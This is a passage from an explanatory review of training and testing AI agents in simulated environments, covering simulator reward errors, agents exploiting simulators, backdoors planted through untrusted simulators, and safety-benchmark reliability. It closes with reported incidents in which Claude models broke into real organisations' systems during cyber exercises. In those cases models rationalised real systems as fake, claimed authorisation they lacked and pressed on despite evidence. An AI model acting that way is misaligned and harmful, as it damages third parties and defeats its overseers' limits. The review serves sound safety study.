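| 30 updates in the actual software, then a rising share of it | 1,440 | 67.0% |
| 30 updates in the actual software, then a random half in each | 1,440 | 68.5% |

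The best mixture beat training in the actual software alone by five points, but that is a difference of only ten test tasks, and each schedule was run only once. The result also depended heavily on when training stopped, since the winning run scored 52.5% after 120 updates and 68.5% after 150. Training in the actual software alone had reached 66.0% after 90 updates, when it had used 1,440 executed groups, the same number as the mixture used in total. The results are better evidence that a mixture can match full execution with 40% fewer executed groups than that it can beat it. They also show fairly clearly that the simulator alone was worse, since it trailed all five times the researchers measured success.

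To see what the simulator-only agent was learning, Mao and colleagues ran saved copies of it through 1,024 attempts in the simulator, then replayed the same actions in the actual software. False successes, which succeeded only in the simulator, rose from 37 after 30 updates to 118 after 60 and 131 after 75. False failures stayed between 8 and 12.

Part of this rise may have occurred because the agent completed more purchases, which gave the simulator more chances to approve a bad one. But between updates 30 and 60, the agent's false successes more than tripled, while its success on the test tasks rose only from 29.5% to 48.5%. We would expect this pattern if the agent was learning to exploit the simulator.

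The researchers also tested how much of the damage came from the rewards alone. In each of two runs, they trained the same saved agent for another 30 updates on simulated pages, changing only the source of the rewards. The agent reached 60.0% with real rewards and 51.0% with simulated ones. In a similar test that corrected half of the groups, the agent reached 45.0% with nothing fixed, 52.5% with only the false failures fixed, 60.5% with only the false successes fixed, and 55.0% with both fixed. Fixing both did worse than fixing only the false successes, which is hard to explain except as variation between runs.

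Correcting the rewards solved only part of the problem. After 75 updates in the simulator, an agent that then received real rewards for half of the groups reached 54.0% at update 150. It reached 63.5% when it also saw the real pages in those groups.

### Choosing which attempts to check

If replaying every attempt would cost too much, the developer has to choose which ones to replay. In Mao and colleagues' replays of nine saved agents, 434 of 1,152 groups contained at least one wrong label, and correcting the labels changed the scores in 422 of them. The scores in the other 12 stayed the same because every label was wrong in the same direction. In one of these, the simulator accepted all eight of the agent's attempts to buy a pair of grey shorts, but the actual software rejected them all.

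The obvious rule is to check the groups that probably contain the most errors, but that rule would put the grey shorts near the top of the list. Mao and colleagues' rule looks for the groups whose scores a check would change most:

1. A small text classifier, trained on attempts that the researchers had already replayed, estimates each attempt's chance of really succeeding.
2. The program uses those chances to draw a hypothetical set of eight outcomes, works out the scores, and measures how far they differ from the simulator's.
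3. It repeats this 128 times and takes the average.
4. It replays the four groups with the largest averages and gives them their real rewards. The other 12 groups keep the simulated rewards.

For a group of eight attempts, the difference that step 2 measures is

$$d=\frac{|A'_1-A_1|+|A'_2-A_2|+\dots+|A'_8-A_8|}{8}$$

where $A_1$ to $A_8$ are the scores under the simulator's outcomes and $A'_1$ to $A'_8$ the scores under the hypothetical ones.

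In one group that the rule ranked highly, the task was to buy a 3.5-ounce product for seasoning meat or seafood for under $20. In several attempts, the agent bought a suitable meat rub. In another, it bought a children's protein shake that the simulated page priced at $100, and the simulator approved the purchase. The replay changed one of the eight labels, and the score for buying the shake fell from +0.24 to −1.64.

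The researchers took an agent that had trained in the simulator for 75 updates, trained it for 45 more, and checked a quarter of the groups. With the rule for choosing which groups to check, the agent succeeded on 61.0% of the 200 test tasks, compared with 59.5% when they checked the most likely errors and 53.5% when they checked groups at random. On 500 other tasks, the success rates were 62.0%, 58.2% and 55.0%, respectively.

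Other comparisons were closer. When training started from scratch, the rule beat random checks by about three points on average over three runs. When the budget allowed checks on only an eighth of the groups, random checks did better, at 62.0% against 59.5% for the rule. In the one comparison the researchers specified in advance, on 500 reserved tasks, the rule scored 66.4% and random checks 64.4%, a difference that could be chance. The rule probably helps, but by less than the 7.5 points in the main result.

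Collecting the classifier's training data took up to 99,197 replayed actions, about three times as many as the checks in a full run from scratch. A classifier trained on less than a tenth of that data did just as well in the only run that used one. A developer can also do without a classifier by checking the groups in which simulated successes and failures are most evenly mixed. In the 45-update test, the result of this method fell between those of random checks and the full rule.

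False successes accounted for most of the distortion in WebShop, but in the household game ALFWorld, Mao and colleagues found 97 false failures and only 45 false successes. Checking only apparent successes would miss the false failures, so a developer has to measure which kind of error is more common before focusing on either.

Yang and colleagues use their real runs differently, to correct the unchecked simulated rewards. They fit a curve that converts simulated scores into real ones and refit it during training. They also give the real runs more weight when the corrected scores are still far from the real ones. The curve never reverses the order of two attempts, but Mao and colleagues point out that it can still make training discourage an attempt it would otherwise have encouraged. If it changes scores of 0, 0.8 and 1 to 0, 0.2 and 1, the middle attempt moves from above the average to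 below it.

### The gains reported for Qwen-AgentWorld

*Qwen-AgentWorld* reports much better results from simulated training. In one experiment, 4,000 simulated environments were built from a small number of recorded sessions with OpenClaw, an assistant that handles email, files and scheduling. Training in them raised a 35-billion-parameter agent's score from 65.4 to 69.7 on one benchmark of such work and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. When a general-purpose model, Qwen3.6-Plus, was the simulator, the scores were 66.7 and 47.8, so most of the improvement depended on the quality of the simulator.

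Two other experiments used *controlled simulation*, in which the simulator follows written instructions. For agents that call software tools, the simulator added errors, split results over several pages and made some batch operations fail halfway. For search agents, it invented worlds, such as one in which 430 people have moved to Mars. An agent can't answer questions about an invented world from memory, so it has to search, and it can't mistake the invented facts for real ones later.

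| Test in a real environment | Before simulated training | After uncontrolled simulation | After controlled simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool Decathlon (tools) | 32.4 | 31.5 | 36.1 |
| MCPMark (tools) | 21.5 | 24.6 | 33.8 |
| WideSearch (collecting facts from the web) | 34.0 | not tested | 50.3 |

The developers also trained the same search agent with a live search engine. Over the first 60 training steps, this version reached 45.6 on WideSearch, compared with 50.3 for the version trained in invented worlds. The simulator was designed to leave part of the answer out of its search results, and the agent trained on them went from opening 2.5 pages per task to 4. Live results often contained enough information by themselves, and the agent trained on those went from 2.5 pages to 1.5.

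### How both findings can hold

Without the control instructions, the Qwen results look much like those of the shopping study. Performance fell slightly on one tool benchmark and rose by three points on the other. The developers blame the simulator's lack of information about the environment, which made its responses unreliable.

The control instructions added difficulties and also specified the final state the task required, which should make the simulator's judgments of success more accurate. For the invented worlds, the developers took each correct answer from a database before training began. In the shopping study, the simulator predicted whether the real shop would accept a purchase, and that prediction was the reward. The Qwen experiments don't separate the benefits of harder practice and better rewards, so either could explain much of the gain.

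The simulators also differed in what they had to get right. WebShop's had to reproduce a particular catalogue, because a wrong guess about an available size teaches the agent something false. An invented world only has to be consistent with itself, since the agent learns a way of searching that works equally well on real websites.

Training in simulation can produce a better agent than training in the real environment. In the office software experiments in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025), an agent trained in simulation completed 64.7% of tasks involving two applications and 34.5% of those involving three, compared with 60.8% and 28.6% after training in the real software. The real software returned short, fixed error messages. The simulator was a less faithful copy, but its messages explained the problem, for example that a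 meeting overlapped with a lunch break, which gave the agent something to correct.

Chen and colleagues' results with their system, DreamGym, fit the case for mixing simulated and real training. With Qwen2.5-7B and group-relative learning, training only in simulation gave 68.3% success in WebShop, compared with 66.1% after 80,000 real steps. In ALFWorld, simulation alone was worse, at 71.0% against 79.8%. Adding 5,000 real steps after the simulated training raised success to 72.1% in WebShop and 82.4% in ALFWorld. The simulator had learned from recordings of the real environments, so even the version with no real steps depended on some real data.

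The Qwen agents' good results on unfamiliar real benchmarks show that they learned more that was useful than harmful, at least for the tasks in those benchmarks. The developers go too far in arguing that these results rule out the worry that the agents had merely exploited the simulator. They don't report how many false successes occurred during training, and the comparison with live search stopped after 60 steps. In the shopping study, false successes were rare after 30 updates but common after 60. Anyone training in a simulator can look for the same trend by periodically replaying a fixed set of tasks and counting the simulated successes that fail.

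### Simulators that someone has tampered with

*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the developer of a simulator can plant hidden behaviour in the agents that other people train in it. When the trained agent observes a particular signal, it takes an action the attacker chose. The attacker only has to change how the simulated environment responds to actions, and doesn't need to see or alter the rewards. The paper concerns reinforcement learning in general, not language-model agents in particular.

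Mao and colleagues check rewards against the real environment, but this might not reveal such an attack, because the rewards can be correct. Ordinary tests may also miss it if they never include the signal. A developer who downloads a simulator therefore has to trust its source as much as the source of any other code or data used in training.

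## Testing an agent in a simulated environment

People may use a test's result to decide whether to deploy an agent, though the test doesn't change the agent itself. The most important simulator errors here are therefore those that change whether the agent passes.

### From scenario to verdict

Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, describe a test in which an agent helps a city office with building permits. It has the four parts that most simulated tests share:

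- The *scenario* gives the agent a role, a task and limits on its authority, and sets the starting state. Here the agent has to prepare a status update for a permit. A summary says that all inspections passed, but the source records show that fire safety still needs a reinspection. The agent must not close the permit before then.
- The *simulated tools* answer the agent's calls and update the state. One returns the inspection records, and another changes the permit's status.
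- The *record of the run* contains every message, call, result and change of state.
- The *judge* uses the record to decide whether the agent stayed within its limits. A program can look for forbidden calls, and a language model or a person can assess the rest.

In the published run, a language model simulated a user who pressed the agent to hurry. The agent looked up the source records, wrote that it had found no discrepancy, and closed the permit. The judge's verdict was "unsafe". A judge that saw only the final status update could not have detected that the update was false.

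### How a wrong state changes the verdict

Suppose a customer returns a kettle and the agent has to refund £30 once. A language model simulates the shop. The simulator confirms the refund, but when the agent looks up the order later, it shows no refund. The agent refunds the customer again, the judge counts two refunds, and the agent fails. The real shop's record would have shown the first refund, so the simulator's error caused the failure. The *Memphis* workers lost credit for their lamps in a similar way.

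The opposite error lets a faulty agent pass. The real payment service sometimes processes a refund but loses the connection before confirming it. An agent that repeats every unconfirmed refund will then pay some customers twice. If the simulated service always confirms refunds, the test will not reveal this fault.

A reviewer can find the invented failure in the record because two of the simulator's responses contradict each other. The record shows no sign of the missing consequence, so the reviewer has to compare the simulator with the real service to find it.

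### Language models as the tools

Ruan and colleagues introduced this kind of test with ToolEmu, published in 2024. GPT-4 simulated 36 toolkits containing 311 tools in 144 test cases. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that a test took about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours in a real sandbox. Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu flagged to be real risks.

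*HAICOSYSTEM* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2024) adds simulated users, some of them malicious. In one of its 132 scenarios, smoke appears in the kitchen of a smart home, and the user tries to convince the agent that there is no fire. The agent can't see the user's goal, the user can't see what the tools return, and only the judge sees the list of safe and risky outcomes.

A check of 100 randomly sampled runs found that 94% were free of critical errors in the simulated tools and 92% had believable users. Given the sample size, the true share of runs without critical tool errors could be from about 88% to 97%. Some tools, such as a traffic-control system, had no real version available, so a checker could only assess whether their results were plausible.

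GPT-4o played the user, simulated the tools and judged the runs, so the judge could share the simulator's mistakes. Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash as user and judge and found the same overall trends. This is evidence that the results don't depend on GPT-4o's judgement, but GPT-4o still simulated the tools.

### What 40 flagged failures in 200 runs can mean

Suppose a developer runs the kettle agent once in each of 200 simulated scenarios, and the judge flags 40 runs as failures. If ToolEmu's 68.8% applies, about 28 of these are real failures and 12 are false alarms. The figure can't be used to estimate how many failures the judge missed in the other 160 runs, because it comes from reviewing only flagged failures.

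| Real failures among the 160 unflagged runs | All real failures | Real failure rate | Share of real failures that the test caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 14% | 100% |
| 16 | 44 | 22% | 64% |
| 40 | 68 | 34% | 41% |

The simulated failure rate is 20% in every row.

Li and colleagues call the remaining 31.2% of ToolEmu's flags a "false positive rate". That term normally means the share of safe runs that a test wrongly flags, which in the top row would be 12 out of 172, or 7%. The 68.8% doesn't apply to an agent that fails less often. If the simulator caught every failure and wrongly flagged 7% of safe runs, an agent with two real failures in 200 runs would produce about 14 false alarms, and only one flag in eight would be real.

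To estimate the failures among the 160 scenarios, the developer can run a random sample of them in the real environment, or in an executable copy if a failure would do damage. The agent should start each scenario from the beginning, because the real tools may respond differently from the simulated ones. The table shows the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate, given each result.

| Unflagged scenarios run for real | If none of them fails | If one in ten fails |
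|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% to 16% | 3% to 30% |
| 50 | 0% to 7% | 4% to 21% |
| 100 | 0% to 4% | 6% to 17% |

If 50 real runs produce no failure, up to about 7% of the unflagged scenarios could still fail, or 11 of the 160. Adding the 28 real failures among the flagged runs gives the agent a failure rate between 14% and about 20%. The developer should also run the flagged scenarios for real rather than rely on ToolEmu's percentage. Choosing the unflagged runs that look most suspicious will probably reveal more failures, but it won't give a failure rate for all 160.

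Running each scenario only once can also make an agent look safer than it is. *SafeAgent* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 in about 50 risky situations based on ToolEmu's cases. GPT-4 chose a safe action in 28.6% of them when asked once, but when asked five times, it chose safely every time in only 8.2%. An agent that faces the same situation every day needs to choose safely each time.

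### Tools written in code

Jia and colleagues used code rather than a language model to run the tools. Each call updates a stored state, and the tool builds its answer from that state, so a recorded refund should still appear at the next lookup.

The benchmark has 1,072 scenarios covering 16 kinds of risk. For each kind, people wrote seven scenarios, a language model generated 100 more, and a filter kept 60 of the generated ones. Twelve agents ran every scenario twice, once with instructions that stressed trust in the agent and once with a warning about safety. On average, the judge found 47.1% of runs unsafe. The rate was below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and above 80% for Llama-3.3-70B. All of these models are older than the current generation.

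The average unsafe share depends on how many turns the test allows, because a shorter test misses errors that would occur later. Agents normally had four turns. In a separate comparison on 180 scenarios, the unsafe share rose from 43.3% with four turns to 49.4% with ten. For scenarios designed to reveal errors that build up over long tasks, it rose from 62.9% to 80.0%.

Two people also labelled each of 160 runs to check the verdicts. They agreed on 80.0% of the runs, and on those GPT-5.4, the main judge, gave the same verdict 85.2% of the time. But they read the same records as the judge, so their labels checked the judge but not the tools. GPT-5.4 had also helped build the tools, expanded the set of scenarios and played the users.

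Tools written in code still leave out consequences that nobody thought of, such as a payment service losing its connection. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their environments can't fully reproduce unreliable tools or ambiguous situations. They propose adding tool failures to the simulator, then running selected scenarios in test versions of real applications, and finally trying agents in limited, monitored real work where a person approves any action with serious consequences.

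### Whether safety benchmarks agree

Benchmarks that measure the same thing well should rank models in roughly the same order. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four benchmarks, none of which uses a language model to simulate its tools. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful requests from its user. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether the agent obeys instructions an attacker has hidden in the data it reads. ODCV-Bench tests whether the agent breaks rules to meet a performance target.

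They used Kendall's $W$ to measure how well the rankings agreed. $W$ is 1 when all the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 for four random rankings. The result was 0.10, so they found no sign of agreement. Grok 4.20, for example, had the worst scores on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the best on AgentDojo.

The benchmarks will probably disagree somewhat, because a model can refuse harmful requests and still follow hidden instructions. Such disagreement would be a reason not to treat one benchmark's score as a measure of general safety, but it would not be evidence that any of the simulated environments is wrong.

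On the two benchmarks that test hidden instructions, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed the attacker in 100% of AgentDojo cases but in none of the 50 InjecAgent cases. Li and colleagues interpret the 100% rate as a real weakness of capable agents that follow every instruction they read. A scoring mistake seems at least as likely, since even an agent with no defences would normally fail to complete some attacks.

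The paper calculates AgentDojo's attack success as one minus a security score. If that score already counted successful attacks, the subtraction would make the safest models look the most vulnerable. Based on the paper's rounded scores, $W$ is 0.19 with the AgentDojo results as published and 0.56 with them reversed, which would be moderate agreement. Until somebody checks the scoring, the study is weak evidence that safety benchmarks contradict each other.

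Li and colleagues also argue that more realistic environments reveal more unsafe behaviour. They compare a failure rate of 23.9% in ToolEmu with rates of 50% to 86% in OpenAgentSafety, which runs real tools in isolated containers. But the 23.9% is for the safest agent that ToolEmu tested, while the other figures cover a range of agents on different tasks. A fair comparison would require running the same agents on the same tasks in both settings.

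### Testing the simulator before trusting its verdict

Engineers who test cars or aircraft in simulation first have to show that the simulator is accurate enough for the purpose. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer et al., 2026) proposes similar requirements, arranged in levels, for simulators that learn from recordings. A simulator has to meet the requirements at each level before it can qualify for the next. The paper is about simulators that generate video for testing robots and self-driving cars, but most of the requirements also make sense for a simulated shop.

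| Level | What the simulator has to show | In a simulated kettle shop |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Its output looks realistic | The pages and messages look like the shop's |
| L1 | Different actions lead to different results | Ordering two kettles and cancelling an order have different effects |
| L2 | It is accurate within stated conditions and for a stated number of steps, and refuses to answer outside them | It handles orders and returns for up to ten steps, and declines to predict a bulk purchase |
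| L3 | Testers can tell its own failures from the agent's | A tester can trace a double refund to the agent or to a lost record |
| L4 | Agents that do well in it also do well in reality, within the stated conditions | Success in the simulated shop predicts success in the real one |

A verdict counts as evidence only at L2 or above, and only under the stated conditions. L2 is difficult to achieve because a learned simulator's limits depend on its training data, so the designer can't simply choose them.

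The main reason for these limits is what Oefinger and colleagues call the *action-coverage gap*. A learned simulator bases its predictions on recordings in which somebody else, such as a human driver, chose the actions. The agent under test may choose an action that is rare or missing in the recordings for a given observation, and the simulator's prediction then has little or no data to support it.

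Suppose the simulated shop was trained on recordings of 10,000 sessions with experienced staff, who refund each return exactly once. No recording shows what happens after a second refund. If the agent tries one, the simulator might return "already refunded", which would make the mistake look harmless, or it might confirm the payment. The test result depends on which response the simulator produces, even though neither is based on a recorded case. The problem is worst in safety tests, which examine actions that careful people avoid and that recordings therefore rarely contain.

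A tester can look for gaps in the simulator's training data by counting how often each of the agent's actions appears there in a similar situation. If the action that decided the verdict rarely appears, the tester should set the verdict aside and run that action in an executable copy of the environment. The developer can also deliberately carry out harmful actions in such a copy and add the recordings to the training data.

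Oefinger and colleagues applied the lower levels to two driving simulators, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025). They gave each simulator 400 short clips of real driving and commanded one of eight manoeuvres, such as a turn. A separate model then estimated which manoeuvre the generated video showed.

| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from real video (FVD, lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
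| Videos that show the commanded manoeuvre (chance: 12.5%) | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Longest tested time with an average error of at most 1.8 m, half a lane | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista's video was closer to real footage, but Epona followed commands better. Choosing the more realistic simulator would therefore have meant choosing the one that simulated the effects of the car's actions less accurately. Two simulators are too few to show how often this happens. Even Epona showed the wrong manoeuvre in almost half of the videos, so a driving program could fail a test in it even if it steered well.

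The higher levels are still largely a proposal. There is no general method yet for detecting when an input falls outside the stated conditions, and telling the simulator's failures from the agent's requires records of real failures, which are scarce. Oefinger and colleagues also leave open whether the levels are in the right order.

### Comparing rankings in the simulator and in reality

The evidence for L4 comes from running the same agents in both places. Suppose three agents succeed in 90%, 80% and 70% of simulated tasks, and in 55%, 60% and 40% of the same tasks in the real shop. Two of the three pairs keep their order and one is reversed. Kendall's $\tau$, which measures agreement between two rankings, subtracts the reversed pairs from the others and divides by the total:

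$$\tau = \frac{2-1}{3} \approx 0.33$$

Here every agent's success rate is at least 20 points higher in the simulator than in reality, but a shop that chose the agent with the highest simulated success rate would get a real success rate only five points below the best available. A simulator can therefore help with choosing an agent even when it is useless for predicting how often that agent will fail.

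Oefinger and colleagues cite WorldGym, a 2025 study of programs that control robot arms, as evidence that rankings in a learned simulator can correlate with real results. But robot arms differ a great deal from software agents, and a correlation over one group of agents may not hold for a new one. A perfect simulated score can also hide differences between agents. In *From Word to World*, GPT-4o-mini scored perfectly in the simulated TextWorld, so no agent could rank above it, even though some of its solutions failed in the real game.

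### Stating the scope of a result

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that a model can attack without harming anybody. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest range in every completed run, without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the quickest in 5 hours and 18 minutes.

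With its cyber safeguards switched off, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in 12 out of 12 runs. The network had no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the model extra access at the start, so the test doesn't support a headline such as "AI can hack any company."

Each condition limits the result in a different way:

- The public version has its safeguards on, so the test doesn't show what an ordinary user could do with it.
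- Nobody was trying to detect and stop the attack. A real security team might have noticed an intruder during those five hours. This isn't peculiar to one test, since AISI has said of its ranges generally that they lack active defenders, defensive software and penalties for setting off alerts.
- The extra access made the attack easier by an unknown amount. Only runs without it can show whether the model would still have succeeded.
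- Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 76% under the same conditions.

The missing defenders are an example of a consequence that the simulator left out. This omission favours the attacker, so the result may overstate the danger to a well-defended company. It doesn't necessarily overstate the danger to every company, because many real networks are less secure than this one. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network whose design had passed a security review, and nobody had planted a way in. The models had to find their own, and that part of the result doesn't depend on whether a defender was watching.

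### A checklist for reading a simulated score

1. Which model, instructions and tools did the test use, and were the safeguards on? A score for one combination may not hold for another.
2. Did code or a language model keep the state? If it was a language model, did the same model also judge the runs?
3. What does the real environment contain that the simulator lacks, such as other customers, lost connections or a security team? Would each omission make the agent look better or worse?
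4. If the simulator learned from recordings, do they include the actions that decided the verdicts?
5. How many of the flagged failures did somebody confirm, and were they failures of this agent or of an older one?
6. How many of the passed runs did somebody repeat in the real environment, and did they choose them at random?
7. How many runs does the score cover, how often did each scenario run, and what happened to runs that didn't finish?
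8. How many turns did the agent have, compared with a normal day's work?
9. How much useful work did the agent complete? Of the 40 safety benchmarks that Li and colleagues surveyed, 24 measure only safety.
10. Has anybody run the same agents in the real environment, and did the ranking hold?
11. Could the agent tell that it was in a test, and might it have behaved differently as a result?
12. Did anything go wrong in the set-up, and does the headline figure still hold without the affected runs?

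## Telling the agent what is real and what is simulated

An agent that works partly in a simulator and partly in the real environment can be wrong at any turn about whether its action has any effect outside the simulator. It can make this error even when it knows exactly how many kettles are in stock, because it may not know whether the kettles are real. The errors in earlier sections are different because they concern what the state is or how an action will change it.

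### Two errors with unequal costs

Suppose the kettle shop keeps a practice copy of its software. According to its instructions, the agent is working in the copy, but a developer has connected it to the live database by mistake. The agent takes the live database for a simulated one, tries a bulk cancellation to see what happens, and cancels 300 customers' real orders.

The agent can also make the opposite mistake and treat the simulation as real. An agent in the practice copy might refuse to run the bulk cancellation that the developer wants to test, or wait for approval from a manager who doesn't exist. Usually this only wastes a run or makes a test score misleading, but it can do more harm if part of the copy is connected to the real world. For example, if the email account works, the agent could write to actual customers about orders that exist only in the copy.

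Because the first error usually costs far more, an agent shouldn't need proof that a system is real before it stops. Let $p$ be the probability that the system is real, $H$ the harm that the action would do there, and $W$ the cost of stopping for nothing. Stopping is the better choice when $pH > (1-p)W$, or

$$p > \frac{W}{W+H}$$

If the harm would be 100 times as bad as a wasted run, the agent should stop when the chance that its environment is real exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. An agent that is 95% sure it is in a simulation should still stop, because that leaves a 5% chance that the environment is real.

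### Three incidents in six runs

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found several cases of the first error in its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Across six of those runs, Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

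The runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but it was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the exercises. The prompt also did not limit where the model could search.

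The 141,006 runs are those in which access was possible. Nobody has reported in how many of them a model encountered a real system and had to decide what to do, so six in 141,006 is not a failure rate.

Three models were involved, and they responded differently to signs that the systems were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7 continued.** In all four of its runs, it eventually wrote that the company it had reached was real. In two, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.
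- **Claude Mythos 5 argued itself back to the simulation.** It wrote that on the real internet its plan would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that the internet was simulated, because it didn't recognise the authorities behind the systems' security certificates and because the systems gave the year as 2026. The certificates and the date were both genuine. A model's training data ends before the model goes into use, so the true date can look invented.
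- **An internal research model stopped.** For most of its run it treated real systems as part of the exercise. It later concluded that one of them had no connection to the exercise, and ended its attack.

In its first explanation, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the fault lay mainly in the test set-up. Anthropic also saw a tentative sign that more advanced models respond better, because the model that stopped was the newest of the three.

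### The reassessment in September

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 9, 2026) revises that explanation. Anthropic now thinks it was wrong to make strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

The assessment also covers a fourth case, which dates from January 2026. In it, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to end the run, but the command didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times, and later it reached real systems. It never described them as simulated, but in 87% of its written reasoning steps it treated them as part of the exercise. A search of about 481 million records found no other case as serious.

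Anthropic identifies two faults in the models. One is *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way favours carrying on. The other is *recklessness*, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when doing so could cause harm.

To test for bias, the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results from its earlier run, one at a time. The copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labelled only 1% that way. It had described 72% as simulated and did not address the question for the rest.

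Part of that gap has causes other than bias. The fresh copies answered a direct question, while the model in the run gave an opinion without being asked. The copies also hadn't read the prompt that called everything a simulation, and anyone who had read it would reasonably need stronger evidence to think otherwise.

A second test is harder to explain that way. The researchers paused the run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. It answered yes up to 88% of the time shortly after it settled on its plan, about 15% of the time by about action 250, and almost never when it carried out the plan around action 1,400. The prompt stayed the same throughout, and the evidence that the systems were real had only grown. In one of these conversations, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered it to 1 or 2% at most when asked why it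 was going ahead. Even a 2% chance would have been reason enough to stop in the example above.

### What changed the models' behaviour

The researchers also replayed parts of the runs with small changes to what the model saw.

| Model | What the researchers added | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | Acted against the real company in 69% of replays |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the business was years old | Did so in 67% |
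| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | Did so in 23%, nearly always by only reading data |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | Never did so |
| Mythos 5 | Strong signs that the system was real | Said it might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but went ahead about as often as before |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was on the public internet | Always dropped its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated one |
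| Research model | Nothing | Backed off within ten actions in 5.5% of replays |
| Research model | A sentence in its own reasoning saying that the environment was real | Backed off in every replay |

Opus 4.7 usually recognised that the company was real, but it was mistaken about having permission to be there. When asked, it said the company was real 89% of the time and claimed to be authorised 75% of the time. When then asked who had authorised it, it admitted every time that its actions were not permitted. Telling such an agent that a system is real does not help, because the agent has already recognised this.

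Mythos 5 is the more troubling case because strong evidence changed only what it wrote about the system. It dropped its plan only after an explicit statement. In one replay it wrote "looks like the real index… or a very complete simulation… proceeding regardless". Measurements of the model's internal activity suggested doubts that it did not write down, but Anthropic considers those results inconclusive.

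The research model's decision to stop, which seemed encouraging in July, was partly luck. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have needed about 120 more actions to have a 50% chance of stopping. If its decisions were closely linked, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

### The re-enactments

Four incidents are too few to compare models, so Anthropic built simulated versions. In the main one, an automated tester gave each model a capture-the-flag task that could not be solved within its stated limits. The researchers counted how many of 150 runs included a severely harmful action by the model, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. A second set of tests used ordinary programming and data tasks that a model could finish only by trying to get past the boundary of its test environment.

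| Model | Severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag task | Tried to cross the boundary in ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 is far worse than the others in the first column. Anthropic describes it as the worst in the second column too, but Anthropic's own figures show a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6 there.

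The first column doesn't support the July report's suggestion that more advanced models respond better. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models in that report, did severe harm in 22% of runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1, a difference slightly larger than chance would usually produce. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are a clear improvement on Mythos 5 but not on the models before it. In the second column, though, the newest models have the lowest rates.

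In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had written that something about the situation was fake. In 76% of Mythos 5's severely harmful runs, it had written that the whole environment was fake. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people or programs it met were actors or bots. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded less often that they were in a simulation, and when they did, they did severe harm less often.

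The percentages don't estimate how often this would happen in ordinary use. The tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often an agent at work is given an impossible task with unclear limits.

### A misleading set-up or a model at fault

There is a good case for blaming the set-up. The prompt falsely described the connection and didn't define the limits of the exercise. One fictional target had almost the same name as a real company. In two of the incidents the intended target had become unreachable, and in one of those the model couldn't end the run. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* takes this view, describing a model that believed incorrect information its environment had accidentally supplied. After the July report, McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, drew the same lesson he had drawn from an earlier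 incident at OpenAI, which he had called more a story about containment than about an attacker.

The set-up alone doesn't explain the harmful actions in the re-enactments, because different models in the same set-up took them at rates ranging from 12% to 82%. Missing limits can't explain them either, since the re-enactment tasks stated their limits, unlike the prompts in the real incidents.

Training also changed the results on the same test. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic dropped some training tasks that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, partly because those training tasks seemed to make the model lazy. In a later experiment, the researchers gave a version from midway through training more tasks of this kind. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, this version averaged 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1. Anthropic now calls dropping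 the tasks a mistake.

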